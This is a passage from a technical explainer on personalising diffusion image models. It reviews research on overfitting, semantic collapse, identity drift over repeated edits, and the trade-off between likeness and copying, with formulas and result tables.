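| Method | DINO on the subject, before | After | CLIP-T, before | After |
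|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 0.730 | 0.809 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| DreamBooth | 0.779 | 0.824 | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.750 | 0.821 | 0.309 | 0.285 |
| MS-Diffusion (encoder) | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.321 | 0.321 |

Likeness rose in every case, but both versions of DreamBooth followed prompts less well afterwards. Kim and colleagues report that all four methods improved on an overall score that weights likeness and prompt fidelity equally. But CLIP-T, which measures prompt fidelity, varies much less between methods than DINO, which measures likeness, so differences in the overall score mostly reflect likeness. The encoder method gained least, perhaps because it was already better at following prompts.

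### Commercial models in late 2026

Most people who use a reference model now do so through a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with the company's image models. It says the new model is better at preserving the subjects of reference photographs and up to 50% faster than Images 2.0, but gives no score for likeness. Axios reporters who tried the model early found it much better at keeping people and pets recognisable (*Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms, including public material from the internet, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from better training pairs.

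Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* reports a character editing score of 1,049 for the model sold as Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026. The original Nano Banana, from August 2025, scored 952, and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 scored 1,025. If these scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Nano Banana 2 to the original about 64% of the time and to GPT-Image 1.5 about 53% of the time. Nano Banana 3, which Google (2026) added to its Flow design tool on 8 December, accepts up to 14 reference pictures to keep characters, products and styles consistent between shots.

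Some companies train an open model themselves. *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) describes how the chatbot company Character.ai trained Alibaba's Qwen-Image further so that a single generation can use reference pictures of several characters, a pose, a style and a location. The company chose this over closed models for speed, cost and control over the training data. Its evidence is side-by-side pictures that it selected itself, with no scores. It trains the model for all its characters together. Training on each one separately would be hard, since a million characters at five minutes each would take a single processor about nine and a half years.

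### When a LoRA is still worth training

A LoRA makes most sense for a subject you will draw many times, such as the hero of a long comic or a product in a catalogue, because you pay for training once and each picture then costs less than it would with a reference. It also makes sense when only small markings distinguish the subject from its lookalikes. The retrieval results favour training for such subjects, but they date from 2025, before Images 2.5 and Nano Banana 3.

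Having many photographs used to be another reason to train, since training can use all of them and most encoder methods took only one. A model that accepts up to 14 references weakens that argument for a single subject, but not for a painting style with hundreds of examples. Training a LoRA requires access to the model's weights, so it isn't possible with ChatGPT or Gemini, but it suits people who run open models on their own computers. They can also train a LoRA on a model that accepts reference images, and give it the photographs as well.

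## Overfitting and neglect of the prompt

Suppose you train a DreamBooth model or a LoRA for too long on four photographs of your dog, all showing it lying on a blue blanket. If you then prompt it for "a [V] dog running on a beach", you may get the dog lying down in the pose from one of the photographs, on blue fabric, with a little sand at the edge. The dog looks just like yours, but the picture follows only part of the prompt.

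A personalised model can neglect the prompt because of *overfitting*, where it has learned the photographs themselves, including their poses and backgrounds. It can also do so because of *semantic collapse*, where the identifier dominates the prompt and the other words have little effect, even though the model can still draw what those words describe. The two often occur together.

### Copied poses and backgrounds

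Li and Zhu describe the aim of personalisation as keeping what the photographs share while leaving out incidental things such as background, viewpoint or pose. If all four photographs show a dog on the same blanket, this aim contradicts itself, because the blanket is both shared and incidental. The loss adds up squared errors over the whole picture, so an error in the blanket counts as much as an equally large error in the dog.

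The toy model used earlier for language drift also works for the blanket, with 1 meaning that the blanket is in the picture and 0 that it isn't. The prior preservation loss keeps $u$, the contribution of the word "dog", near 0, because the class pictures show dogs in all sorts of places. That leaves the identifier's contribution at $v = 1$, so [V] alone accounts for the blanket. Prior preservation keeps the blanket out of the meaning of "dog", but it doesn't separate your dog from its surroundings.

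A fuller caption does more to keep the model from associating the blanket with [V]. With "a [V] dog on a blue blanket", the extra words contribute about 1 before fine-tuning starts, since the model can already generate a blue blanket. The error for the blanket is therefore close to 0, and training changes $v$ very little. Varied photographs also help. If the blanket is in only one of the four photographs, the loss is lowest at $v = \tfrac{1}{4}$.

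The same reasoning suggests leaving the subject's own details out of the caption, because [V] doesn't need to learn any detail that the caption explains. In *APT*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the model struggled to learn the subject's details when captions described them in detail. They had GPT-4o write captions that covered the background and described the subject as simply as possible.

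Longer training makes the model more likely to copy the training photographs. Early on, much of the error that training can remove comes from the dog itself, which is in every photograph. Once the model has learned the dog, more of the remaining error comes from details of single photographs, such as a fold in the blanket, and further training teaches it those details. Ruiz and colleagues found that the subject often reverted to the views in the photographs when they trained for too long. They also got pictures close to the training photographs when the prompt described a setting like the original one.

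Overfitting can also affect how the subject fills the frame. The original Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) may draw a person wearing a backpack when asked for "a photo of a backpack". Chae and colleagues found that after DreamBooth training it drew the backpack alone, often large and close up. Requested styles also weakened, and a pair of sneakers lost its impressionist look. The severity depends on the subject. By the end of training, the model's noise estimates differed from the original model's more than twice as much for one backpack as for a fringed boot.

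### Places the model can't draw

Some prompts fail for a different reason. When Ruiz and colleagues prompted for a subject on the International Space Station or on the moon, the pictures didn't show the right surroundings. The researchers suggest that the model may know too little about such places, or that the subject and the place rarely appeared together in its original training pictures.

You can check whether fine-tuning caused the problem by prompting the original model for "a backpack on the moon". If the original model succeeds, fine-tuning is probably the cause. If it fails too, the remedies below are unlikely to help, because they keep the personalised model close to the original.

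### How a word takes over a prompt

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of semantic collapse in *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment*. They used both Textual Inversion and DreamBooth to teach a model the actor Henry Cavill's face from 16 photographs. In Textual Inversion, the new word started as a copy of "man".

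They then had a language model write 200 sentences on varied topics, such as a man waiting for a bus in heavy rain or climbing Mount Everest. Each sentence was 10 to 30 words long and contained the word "man". They made a copy of the sentences with the learned word in place of "man", ran both sets through the text encoder at successive points in training, and measured the distances between the results.

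The two sets moved steadily apart, which means the learned word was losing the meaning of "man". The sentences containing the learned word also became more alike, so the bus stop and Mount Everest made less and less difference to the encoding. They also moved closer to a third set of 200 plain prompts such as "a portrait of a [V]". The denoiser receives only the encoding, so a prompt about climbing Everest had become more like a prompt for a portrait.

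The pictures changed in the same way. Bui and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt and found that as training went on, the face looked more like the real one but the pictures matched the rest of the prompt less well. With the prompt "wearing glasses and writing in a red notebook", the face became easier to recognise and the writing harder to make out. But collapse sometimes helped. Early in training, some prompts gave pictures that showed mostly the setting and little of the man, and he became more visible as the word grew stronger.

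Bui and colleagues tested how the amount of training affects prompts that combine two learned words. They trained one word for a man and another for a dog separately, then put both in prompts such as one where the man touches the dog beside a park bench. They kept the man's word fixed and tried versions of the dog's word from different points in its training. The pictures showed mainly the man when the dog's word had fewer than about 400 training steps, but with more steps they showed mainly the dog, and the man was often missing.

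They trace the problem to the learned vector. Any change to the vector that makes the photographs easier to denoise lowers the loss, and nothing keeps the vector similar to those of ordinary words. Over training it grew much longer than the vectors for "man", "woman" and "person", approaching the length of those for the special markers that open and close every prompt. Its cosine similarity to "man" also fell sharply. Their settings for the repair, described below, imply that the learned vector ended up about twice as long as the one for "man".

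This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a learned word takes most of the cross-attention in a prompt. It is still unclear how much of the damage comes from the vector's length and how much from its direction, though the tests of the repair suggest that direction matters more.

Collapse can occur without language drift, since it also happens in Textual Inversion, which leaves the denoiser and every other word unchanged. DreamBooth can have both problems. In the DreamBooth version that Bui and colleagues used, training changes the text encoder instead of the subject word's vector, but the encoding of the whole prompt drifts in the same way.

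Collapse can also affect other people in the picture. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the prompt was "a [V] man handshaking with a man", the second man often had the subject's face. The identifier for a man could even affect the word "kid", so that the model produced a child with some of the subject's adult features.

### Shortening and turning the learned word

The repair by Bui and colleagues needs no further training. Before generating a picture, it shortens the learned vector and turns it part of the way back towards "man". Let $v$ be the learned vector, $m$ the vector for "man" and $\theta$ the angle between them. The first step gives both vectors the same length, $\ell$ times the length of $m$:

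$$\tilde{v} = \ell\,\|m\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \tilde{m} = \ell\, m$$

The second step turns $\tilde{v}$ through a fraction $\rho$ of the angle:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sin((1-\rho)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde{v} + \frac{\sin(\rho\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\tilde{m}$$

The default settings are $\ell = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$. If the learned vector is twice as long as "man" and at 60° to it, the repair shortens it to 1.5 times the length of "man" and turns it 12° towards "man". The weights in the second formula are 0.86 for the learned vector and 0.24 for "man". For DreamBooth, the program encodes the prompt twice, once with "[V] man" and once with plain "man", and adjusts the encoding of every token in the same way.

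Lengths between one and five times that of "man" gave similar likeness, whereas the angle mattered a great deal. This is how the scores for Textual Inversion changed as the learned vector turned further:

| Fraction of the angle turned | CLIP-T | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.265 | 0.735 |
| 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.696 |
| 0.30 | 0.280 | 0.673 |
| 0.35 | 0.282 | 0.636 |

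The first 20% gives most of the improvement in fit to the prompt. Beyond that, each small gain costs more likeness.

With DreamBooth on nine subjects, mostly objects and pets, the repair raised CLIP-T from 0.212 to 0.231. It also raised CLIP-I from 0.782 to 0.827, which is surprising for a method that pulls the subject back towards its class. Most of that rise came from a cat, a wooden pot and a table, while likeness fell for a flower and a barn. The unrepaired pictures were sometimes distorted, so correcting the distortion may have improved likeness more than the pull towards the class reduced it.

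The repair reduced similarity to the subject more clearly on ten people's faces. In the average of the per-person results, CLIP-T rose from 0.242 to 0.253 and CLIP-I fell from 0.633 to 0.588, though the paper's summary table gives changes about half as large. Prompt fidelity improved less in models that take a reference picture as input. CLIP-T rose by at most 0.005 for EasyControl and OminiControl, two such methods built on FLUX.

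The repair also weakens Anti-DreamBooth, a privacy tool that makes tiny changes to people's photographs so that a model trained on them produces distorted faces. Bui and colleagues found that the more of these altered photographs they used, the further the prompt's encoding drifted from "man". Turning the encoding back made the faces less distorted and more like the real person, so the model had learned the face despite the changes.

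### Separating the subject from the drift

The same group looked for a more precise correction in *Adaptive Subspace Projection*. Nguyen and colleagues encoded the same sentence with "[V] man" and with "man", then subtracted the second encoding from the first to isolate what the identifier adds. Across many sentences, these differences had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, so much of what [V] adds is the same whatever the sentence.

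Their simpler method averages these differences into one set of numbers, $r$, and adds it to the encoding of the ordinary sentence:

$$\text{new encoding} = \tau_0(\text{"a man climbing Everest"}) + r$$

$\tau_0$ is the original text encoder, before fine-tuning. Training had also shifted the encoder's representation of "man". On the nine subjects, switching to $\tau_0$ raised CLIP-T from 0.242 to 0.258 but lowered CLIP-I from 0.818 to 0.783.

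The other method keeps more of the detail in each sentence's difference. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the differences vary most (two for faces, five for objects), and keeps only the part of each difference that lies along them. Keeping more directions improves likeness but brings back some of the collapse.

These are the results for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

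| | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine subjects, DreamBooth | 0.219 | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Nine subjects, average difference | 0.258 | 0.783 | 0.597 |
| Nine subjects, main directions | 0.245 | 0.796 | 0.621 |
| Ten faces, DreamBooth | 0.246 | 0.620 | 0.473 |
| Ten faces, average difference | 0.264 | 0.612 | 0.443 |
| Ten faces, main directions | 0.254 | 0.634 | 0.469 |

Likeness scores fall sharply on the nine subjects. Some of the fall occurs because the model no longer copies backgrounds, which had inflated the scores, but human raters also saw a loss. For a plush tortoise, the average-difference method raised their marks for fit to the prompt from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10 and lowered those for identity from 7.6 to 6.8. The trade-off was poor with Custom Diffusion, which already followed prompts well. There the tortoise's mark for the prompt rose from 8.5 to 8.9, while its mark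 for identity fell from 7.0 to 4.5.

Nguyen and colleagues also report better prompt scores than the earlier repair. But their subject-by-subject figures for that repair almost exactly match those Bui and colleagues had already published for models with different starting scores, so the comparison doesn't show which repair is better. On a FLUX model, where Nguyen and colleagues adjusted only a single vector summarising the prompt, neither repair made much difference. CLIP-T for faces rose from 0.248 to 0.249.

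### Slowing down where the model overfits

Other remedies change the training itself. APT, short for Adaptive Personalized Training, measures overfitting as it happens and weakens the training in response. Chae and colleagues compare the original model's loss on the photographs, $L_{\text{orig}}$, with the fine-tuned model's loss, $L_{\text{ft}}$, using running averages at each of ten ranges of noise:

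$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-T\,(L_{\text{orig}} - L_{\text{ft}})}$$

$T$ is the number of noise levels, 1,000 in the paper's example. If fine-tuning has lowered the loss by 0.001, then $\gamma = 1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. APT multiplies the loss for that range of noise by $1 - \gamma$, so the photographs count for 37% as much. It also uses $\gamma$, up to a limit of 0.8, as the chance of zooming out from a photograph or rotating it by up to 15°, which makes the layout harder to memorise. The indicator rose fastest at low noise levels, where the model determines fine detail.

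The loss also falls when the model learns the subject, so $\gamma$ slows learning of both the dog and the blanket. APT therefore adds two penalties that keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. One applies to the average and spread of the denoiser's activations. The other applies to the cross-attention for every word in the prompt, because fine-tuning had changed the attention to other words as well as to the identifier.

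The test used SDXL with rank-32 LoRAs. HPSv2 predicts how much people will like a picture for its prompt, and FID here measures how much the personalised model's pictures differ from those SDXL made before fine-tuning (lower is better).

| | HPSv2 | FID | Likeness (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no personalisation | 0.295 | – | 0.625 |
| DreamBooth | 0.272 | 53.1 | 0.681 |
| DreamBooth with adaptive training only | 0.275 | 46.9 | 0.670 |
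| Full APT | 0.288 | 42.0 | 0.660 |

Full APT loses more than a third of the likeness that DreamBooth gains. SDXL, in the first row, scores 0.625 without having seen the subject. DreamBooth raises that score by 0.056, and full APT raises it by only 0.035. Chae and colleagues argue that the score favours close-up pictures, which APT avoids, and this probably explains part of the difference.

In a study, 20 people chose APT 56.1% of the time, DreamBooth 22.8% and Direct Consistency Optimization 21.1%. But one criterion was similarity to the composition of SDXL's own picture, which may have favoured APT because its penalties are meant to keep the model close to SDXL.

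Keeping the new model close to the original can also distort the subject. When Chae and colleagues personalised a cute "monster toy", the ordinary meaning of "monster" could make the toy look too frightening. A weaker attention penalty helps, but its strength needs some tuning for each subject. APT also has to run the original model alongside the new one throughout training.

### Anchoring the subject to its class

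Yang, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Anchor to Expand*, found that prior preservation leaves a gap. It protects the prompt "a dog" but puts no direct limit on how far "a [V] dog" moves away from it. They measured the distance between the personalised model's estimates for the subject and the original model's for the class, and it kept growing during training even with prior preservation. Their loss limits that distance directly:

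$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\|_2^2 + w\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t, c')\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are the encoded captions "a photo of a [V] dog" and "a photo of a dog". Both terms use the same noised photograph $z_t$. The first trains the model to find the static $\epsilon$, as usual. The second, the anchor, penalises the model for moving away from the original model's estimate for an ordinary dog.

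Yang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training on a mixture of the true static and the original model's estimate, in which the true static has a share of $1/(1+w)$. That share is about 56% at $w = 0.8$, the value they use for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the toy model, your dog's white streak would therefore reach only about 56% of its true strength. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates what a prompt adds, so it may make up some of the difference when the model generates a picture.

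| Model | Method | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBooth | 0.304 | 0.776 | 0.590 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.320 | 0.731 | 0.487 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Anchored LoRA | 0.306 | 0.783 | 0.605 |
| SDXL | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.311 | 0.794 | 0.659 |
| SDXL | Anchored LoRA | 0.315 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.319 | 0.745 | 0.511 |
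| Stable Diffusion 3 | Anchored LoRA | 0.319 | 0.758 | 0.568 |

The anchored model scores slightly higher than full DreamBooth on all three measures. Compared with the LoRA version on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scores much higher on likeness but lower on fit to the prompt. Yang and colleagues think this LoRA version had hardly learned the subject, which makes prompts easy to follow. If so, it is also a weak baseline for likeness. In their user study, 20 people preferred the anchored model overall 78.5% of the time and full DreamBooth 14.3%.

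In tests with different weights, the anchor still reduced likeness somewhat. With no anchor ($w = 0$), CLIP-I was above 0.8 and CLIP-T below 0.3. At $w = 1$, CLIP-T was above 0.3 but DINO had fallen below 0.6. The anchor also has to be the right class. Anchoring a teapot to "clock" instead of "teapot" lowered DINO from 0.500 to 0.433.

The method still struggled with cartoon characters, and some pictures missed part of the prompt. Yang and colleagues used weights of 0.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1.0 for SDXL and 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 3, and found that the best weight also varied by subject. Changing the weight requires retraining, whereas you can change the angle in Bui and colleagues' repair for each picture.

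## Identity drift: when the subject stops looking like itself

A personalised model can also keep too little of the subject, so that the generated subject differs from the real one in shape, markings or features. This is called *identity drift*. For example, a prompt for "a [V] dog running on a beach" might produce a convincing dog on a beach, but with the white streak on its face too wide or on the wrong side. Drift can occur because the scene changes the subject's appearance, the class prior fills in details that the photographs left open, or the parts of the system that handle fine texture lose it or invent it.

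### Colours that leak in from the scene

Ruiz and colleagues found that a backpack changed colour when the prompt put it on blue fabric or on the Bolivian salt flats. They call this context-appearance entanglement. The 3 on an alarm clock's face turned blue in much the same way when Imagen and DALL-E 2 drew the clock from a text description, so fine-tuning doesn't create the fault.

Cross-attention probably explains part of the drift. If a location in the backpack gives most of its weight to "backpack" but a little to "blue", some blue enters the backpack. This can happen at many layers and at every denoising step.

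Some change of colour is correct. A real grey backpack on blue fabric picks up blue light, and realistic lighting is one of DreamBooth's strengths. Training photographs taken in several kinds of light should help the model learn which colours belong to the backpack.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *In-Loop Model Adaptation*, tried to keep the subject looking the same while the scene changes. They started from a model that takes in the photograph through a second cross-attention. They ran the sampler backwards from the photograph to noise and stored the partly noised picture at each step. They also ran it forwards from the prompt alone and stored the noise estimates. At each step of generating the final picture, they adjusted the matrices that feed the photograph into the model. One loss kept the subject's region close to the stored versions of the photograph, and another kept the noise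 estimate close to the prompt-only one.

The subject's region consists of the locations whose attention to the class noun is more than $m$ times the average, so raising $m$ shrinks the region. For a backpack in the snow and a dog in the jungle, $m = 0.6$ gave pictures that closely resembled the reference, while $m = 1.8$ kept less of the subject. Adjusting $m$ changes the balance between subject and scene, but the conflict between them remains.

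### Details that the photographs leave open

Ruiz and colleagues trained a model on four photographs of a cat, all taken from the front, then generated the cat from the side, above, below and behind. The model preserved the intricate fur pattern on the cat's forehead when the view changed. None of the photographs shows the cat's back, so nobody can check the generated fur there against them.

In the toy model from earlier, a marking that no photograph shows adds nothing to the loss, so training leaves the identifier's contribution at 0 and "a [V] cat" is drawn with the same back as "a cat". A real model can do better because its class prior includes the fact that a cat with tabby stripes on its forehead usually has them on its back too. But if no photograph shows the single white patch near your cat's tail, the model can only get it right by luck.

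Ruiz and colleagues report that some pictures contain hallucinated features, or details that the real subject lacks. They say this depends on the strength of the model's prior and on how complicated the requested change is, but they don't count how often it happens. The obvious remedy is to add a photograph of the subject from behind to the training set. The retrieval test by Kilrain and colleagues can catch such errors, because a zebra with invented stripes doesn't match the right individual.

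### Texture lost in enlargement

Imagen generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, then uses two enlarging models to bring it to 256 by 256 and finally 1,024 by 1,024. The final picture has 256 times as many pixels as the first, so most of its fine texture comes from the enlarging models. If the clock fills half the width of the first picture, a numeral an eighth as wide as the clock is only four pixels across, which is too few to show its typeface.

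Ruiz and colleagues compared three versions of this stage. When they left the enlarging models unchanged, the subject gained fine patterns that the real one doesn't have. When they fine-tuned these models on the photographs with Imagen's usual settings, the subject's real patterns came out blurred.

The blur came from noise that Imagen's training adds to the small pictures given to its enlarging models. The noise makes the models more tolerant of flaws in those pictures, but it also hides faint detail. A model trained on squared error then minimises its error by averaging over all the details the noise could be hiding, which produces a blur. Ruiz and colleagues lowered the noise level from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ while fine-tuning the first enlarging model, and the pictures kept the subject's detail without blurring or invented patterns.

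Judging by eye, they found that most subjects needed fine-tuning of the first enlarging model, while fine-tuning the second helped only some subjects with very fine detail. Stable Diffusion has no enlarging stage, but its decoder can also lose fine texture.

### Patterns that don't fit in a feature vector

Models that take a reference photograph as input can lose texture earlier, when an encoder turns the photograph into numbers. Guo and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction*, argue that encoding the whole subject as a single vector captures its general appearance but averages out lettering, logos and fine patterns.

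Two drinks cans with the same shape and colours but different small print will have almost identical CLIP vectors, like the two yellow clocks. The vector doesn't specify which small print to draw, so the denoiser produces a smudge or meaningless text that looks plausible.

Giving the denoiser more of the photograph reduces identity drift but doesn't eliminate it. OminiControl gives the denoiser many tokens from the reference photograph, yet it still distorted a backpack's pattern in Guo and Yu's comparison. They attribute this to the model having to work out a new pose and background while also reproducing fine detail.

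To address this, they split the work into two passes. The first produces a Canny edge map of the new picture, a drawing of its sharp edges that includes the outlines of letters. The second turns the edge map into a full picture, taking colour and material from the photograph. Each pass uses its own small LoRA on a frozen FLUX.1 model.

Guo and Yu trained three methods on the same data, and GPT-4.1 rated their results on the DreamBooth test set for consistency with the subject, on a scale from 0 to 10. The two-pass method scored 7.05, OminiControl 6.05 and IP-Adapter 4.05. Part of the two-pass method's gain came from 100,000 extra training pairs showing objects with lettering. Guo and Yu made each pair by generating a picture of an object and having another model rotate it, and they kept the pair only if a text-recognition program found the same legible text in both pictures. Without the extra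 pairs, the two-pass method still scored 6.76, so most of its lead over OminiControl seems to come from the edge map.

The extra pairs mattered more for lettering, raising the accuracy of text in the generated pictures from 65.2% to 85.7%. The two-pass approach also helped on FLUX.1 Kontext, a stronger starting model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its consistency score from 8.32 to 8.46, while the two-pass approach raised it to 8.86.

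A weak point in this evidence is that the judge, GPT-4.1, may miss the kind of detail that the edge map is meant to preserve. In an earlier test, GPT-4o gave high ratings to zebras with the wrong stripes. The method also takes longer than a single pass, and any mistake in the edge map carries over into the picture.

### Training on generated pictures

*ReGain* shows that training a model on generated pictures of a subject makes its output look less like that subject, even when the pictures come from a model that already draws the subject well. This is a risk if you have only one good photograph of your dog and train on variations made with an image editor.

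The experiment trained two models for each of the 30 DreamBooth subjects. The first learned from real photographs. The second started from the same base model and followed the same recipe, but trained on five pictures generated by the first. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the DINO score fell from 0.681 for the first model to 0.611 for the second. The second model's subjects also came out too vivid, with 18% more colour saturation and 22% more contrast than the first model's.

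*ReGain* traces the fault to classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between the noise estimate with the prompt and the estimate without it. In both models the two estimates have almost the same length, $r$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, the length of the difference is

$$\|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing\| \approx 2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

Training on generated pictures hardly changed $r$ but widened the angle, which made the difference 48% longer on average. A guidance scale of 7.5 then acts roughly like a scale of 11. Guidance that is too strong is known to produce harsh, oversaturated pictures. The extra length was greatest in fine detail. For a model trained on a dog, the prompt "a photo of a dog" showed nearly all of the extra length, "cat" showed about half, and "chair" and "beach" showed almost none.

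It is still unclear why the angle widens. The generated pictures were about as varied as the photographs, and generating them with weaker guidance reduced the excess by only about 12%.

The correction works during image generation and needs no real photographs. It first adds noise to the training pictures and runs both the personalised and original models on them to measure the excess at each denoising step, separately for coarse and fine detail. When the personalised model generates a new picture, the sampler reduces the guidance by that amount in the subject's region only.

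| Stable Diffusion 1.5, full DreamBooth | DINO | CLIP-T | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 0.681 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| Trained on generated pictures | 0.611 | 0.289 | 0.355 |
| Same model, guidance scale lowered to 3 | 0.647 | 0.281 | 0.292 |
| Same model, with the correction | 0.647 | 0.290 | 0.309 |

Lowering the guidance scale to 3 gives the same DINO score as the correction, but the pictures follow the prompt less well because this also weakens guidance on the scene. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction closed 51 to 64% of the gap across three measures of likeness, for both full DreamBooth and LoRA. On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it closed 20 to 46%. Some of the remaining gap may be permanent, because changing the guidance can't restore a marking that was already wrong in the generated pictures.

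### Drift over repeated edits

Drift can also build up when each edit starts from the result of the last. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, applied four edits in a row to photographs of celebrities, using six models and about a million pictures. After each edit, they used a face-recognition network to compare the face with other photographs of the same person. The table gives the average fall in similarity over the four edits, relative to the unedited photograph, for one of their two sets of faces.

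| Model | Hair edits | Hats and glasses | Pose edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 24.6% | 25.4% | 37.5% |
| Nano Banana | 23.1% | 33.5% | 32.4% |
| Bagel | 18.8% | 27.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.6% |

FLUX.1-dev lost 89%, probably because it is a text-to-image model and not an editor. The pose figures overstate the drift, because turning the head lowers the similarity between real photographs too. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured an average similarity of only 0.521 between two real photographs of the same person.

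The models also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. When asked for a bob cut, for example, they often made the hair straight or brown as well. Nair and colleagues counted more of these changes on men's faces than on women's, especially dark-skinned men's, and more on older faces.

Errors can accumulate because each edit takes the previous output as its reference. If one edit narrows your dog's streak slightly, the next edit will at best preserve the narrower one. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes areas outside the edit drifting over several rounds towards textures the generator tends to produce, even when each picture looks realistic. This resembles the class prior filling in a cat's back, except that the original picture did show the lost detail.

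Keeping the earlier pictures in the model's context may not be enough to prevent drift. When Nano Banana edited a comic page one panel at a time, it redrew the whole page for each edit, and lettering in finished panels became blurred or changed. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) attributes this to encoding and decoding the picture in every round, and suggests copying the untouched areas back from the earlier version. The equivalent precaution for new pictures of your dog is to start each one from the original photograph.

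Newer models still deteriorate over repeated edits. *MTEdit* (2026) scored visual quality across eight successive edits in 5,000 cases. GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite scored similarly after the first edit, but by the eighth they had fallen to 3.83, 3.70 and 3.51. The paper's own method for producing such sequences stayed between 4.27 and 4.30. These scores measure picture quality, not likeness, and a picture can stay sharp while the person in it changes. In an example from *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026), a model followed all ten instructions, but a chef's appearance began to shift at the first edit and had changed substantially by the tenth. Adding a training component meant to protect identity largely prevented this.

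Short tests and automatic scores can both miss such changes. *ACEdit* (2026) points out that established benchmarks stop after three to five edits, and it uses ten. *Banana100* (2026) edited pictures 100 times in a row, many of them with Nano Banana Pro. The results developed static and a greenish tint, but some automatic quality scores ranked pictures in the opposite order to people.

### Between drifting and copying

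Making a model follow its reference photograph more closely reduces drift, but the model may then copy the photograph unchanged. Xu and colleagues built a test that separates the two faults. Each of its 435 cases has a reference photograph of each person, a prompt, and a target, which is a different real photograph that the prompt describes. The generated picture should be as close as possible to the target, not to the reference.

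Let $\theta_{gt}$ be the angle between the face-recognition vectors of the generated face and the target, $\theta_{gr}$ the angle between the generated face and the reference, and $\theta_{tr}$ the angle between the two real photographs. The copying score is

$$M = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

The score is 1 for an exact copy of the reference and −1 for an exact match with the target. InstantID's average similarities correspond to angles of about 62.4° to the target and 42.8° to the reference, and the real photographs are about 58.6° apart. Its score is therefore (62.4 − 42.8)/58.6, or about 0.33.

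| Test with one person | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target photograph | 0.521 | 1.000 | –0.999 |
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.099 |

InstantID's faces are much closer to the reference than another real photograph of the same person would be, which is a sign of copying. FLUX.1 Kontext has a low copying score because its faces have drifted from both photographs. Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested lie close to a single curve, where a better likeness comes with more copying.

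Their own model, WithAnyone, departs from this curve, and they credit its training pairs. In one phase, half of the training examples used two different photographs of the same person as reference and target. In the test with two people per picture, skipping that phase raised the copying score from 0.161 to 0.239 and left the similarity to the target unchanged. WithAnyone's training also rewarded similarity as measured by a face-recognition network, which may raise its score in a test of the same kind. But ten people who ranked 230 groups of pictures placed it first for both likeness and lack of copying.

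Copying may begin early in denoising. *MorphSIG* (2026) argues that fine detail from the reference dominates the first steps, when the layout is forming, and sets the pose too soon. Its method withholds that detail at first and restores it gradually.

Copying can also make a correction for drift look better than it is, because near-copies of the reference get high identity scores without carrying out the edit. *Mind the RefGAP* (2026) adjusts how strongly a model attends to its reference. With a constant adjustment, 57.7% of Qwen-Image-Edit's pictures were near-copies, compared with 9.1% with the paper's own adjustment. The paper therefore also reports results that count near-copies as zero.

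*Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) found that video models that copy their references drift when the subject has to appear from an angle the references don't show. It also found that models that generalise better make too little use of the references, even where copying would be right. The copying models did better on the usual scores, but the rankings could reverse when the test required models to go beyond their references. The new rankings agreed much better with people's judgements.

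## Why diffusion models produce new images at all, and how far they reach

A diffusion model that removed noise from its training pictures as well as possible could only reproduce those pictures. Real models can produce new ones, such as a picture of a dog in a bucket that was not in the training data, so they must fall short of the best possible denoiser in some way that lets them do this.

### The best denoiser only copies

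Suppose the training collection holds $n$ pictures, $x_1$ to $x_n$. Many of them could have produced a given mixture $z = \alpha x_i + \sigma\epsilon$ with the right static, and the answer with the lowest squared error is their average, with each picture weighted by how likely it is to be the right one. Because the static comes from a bell curve, the best estimate is

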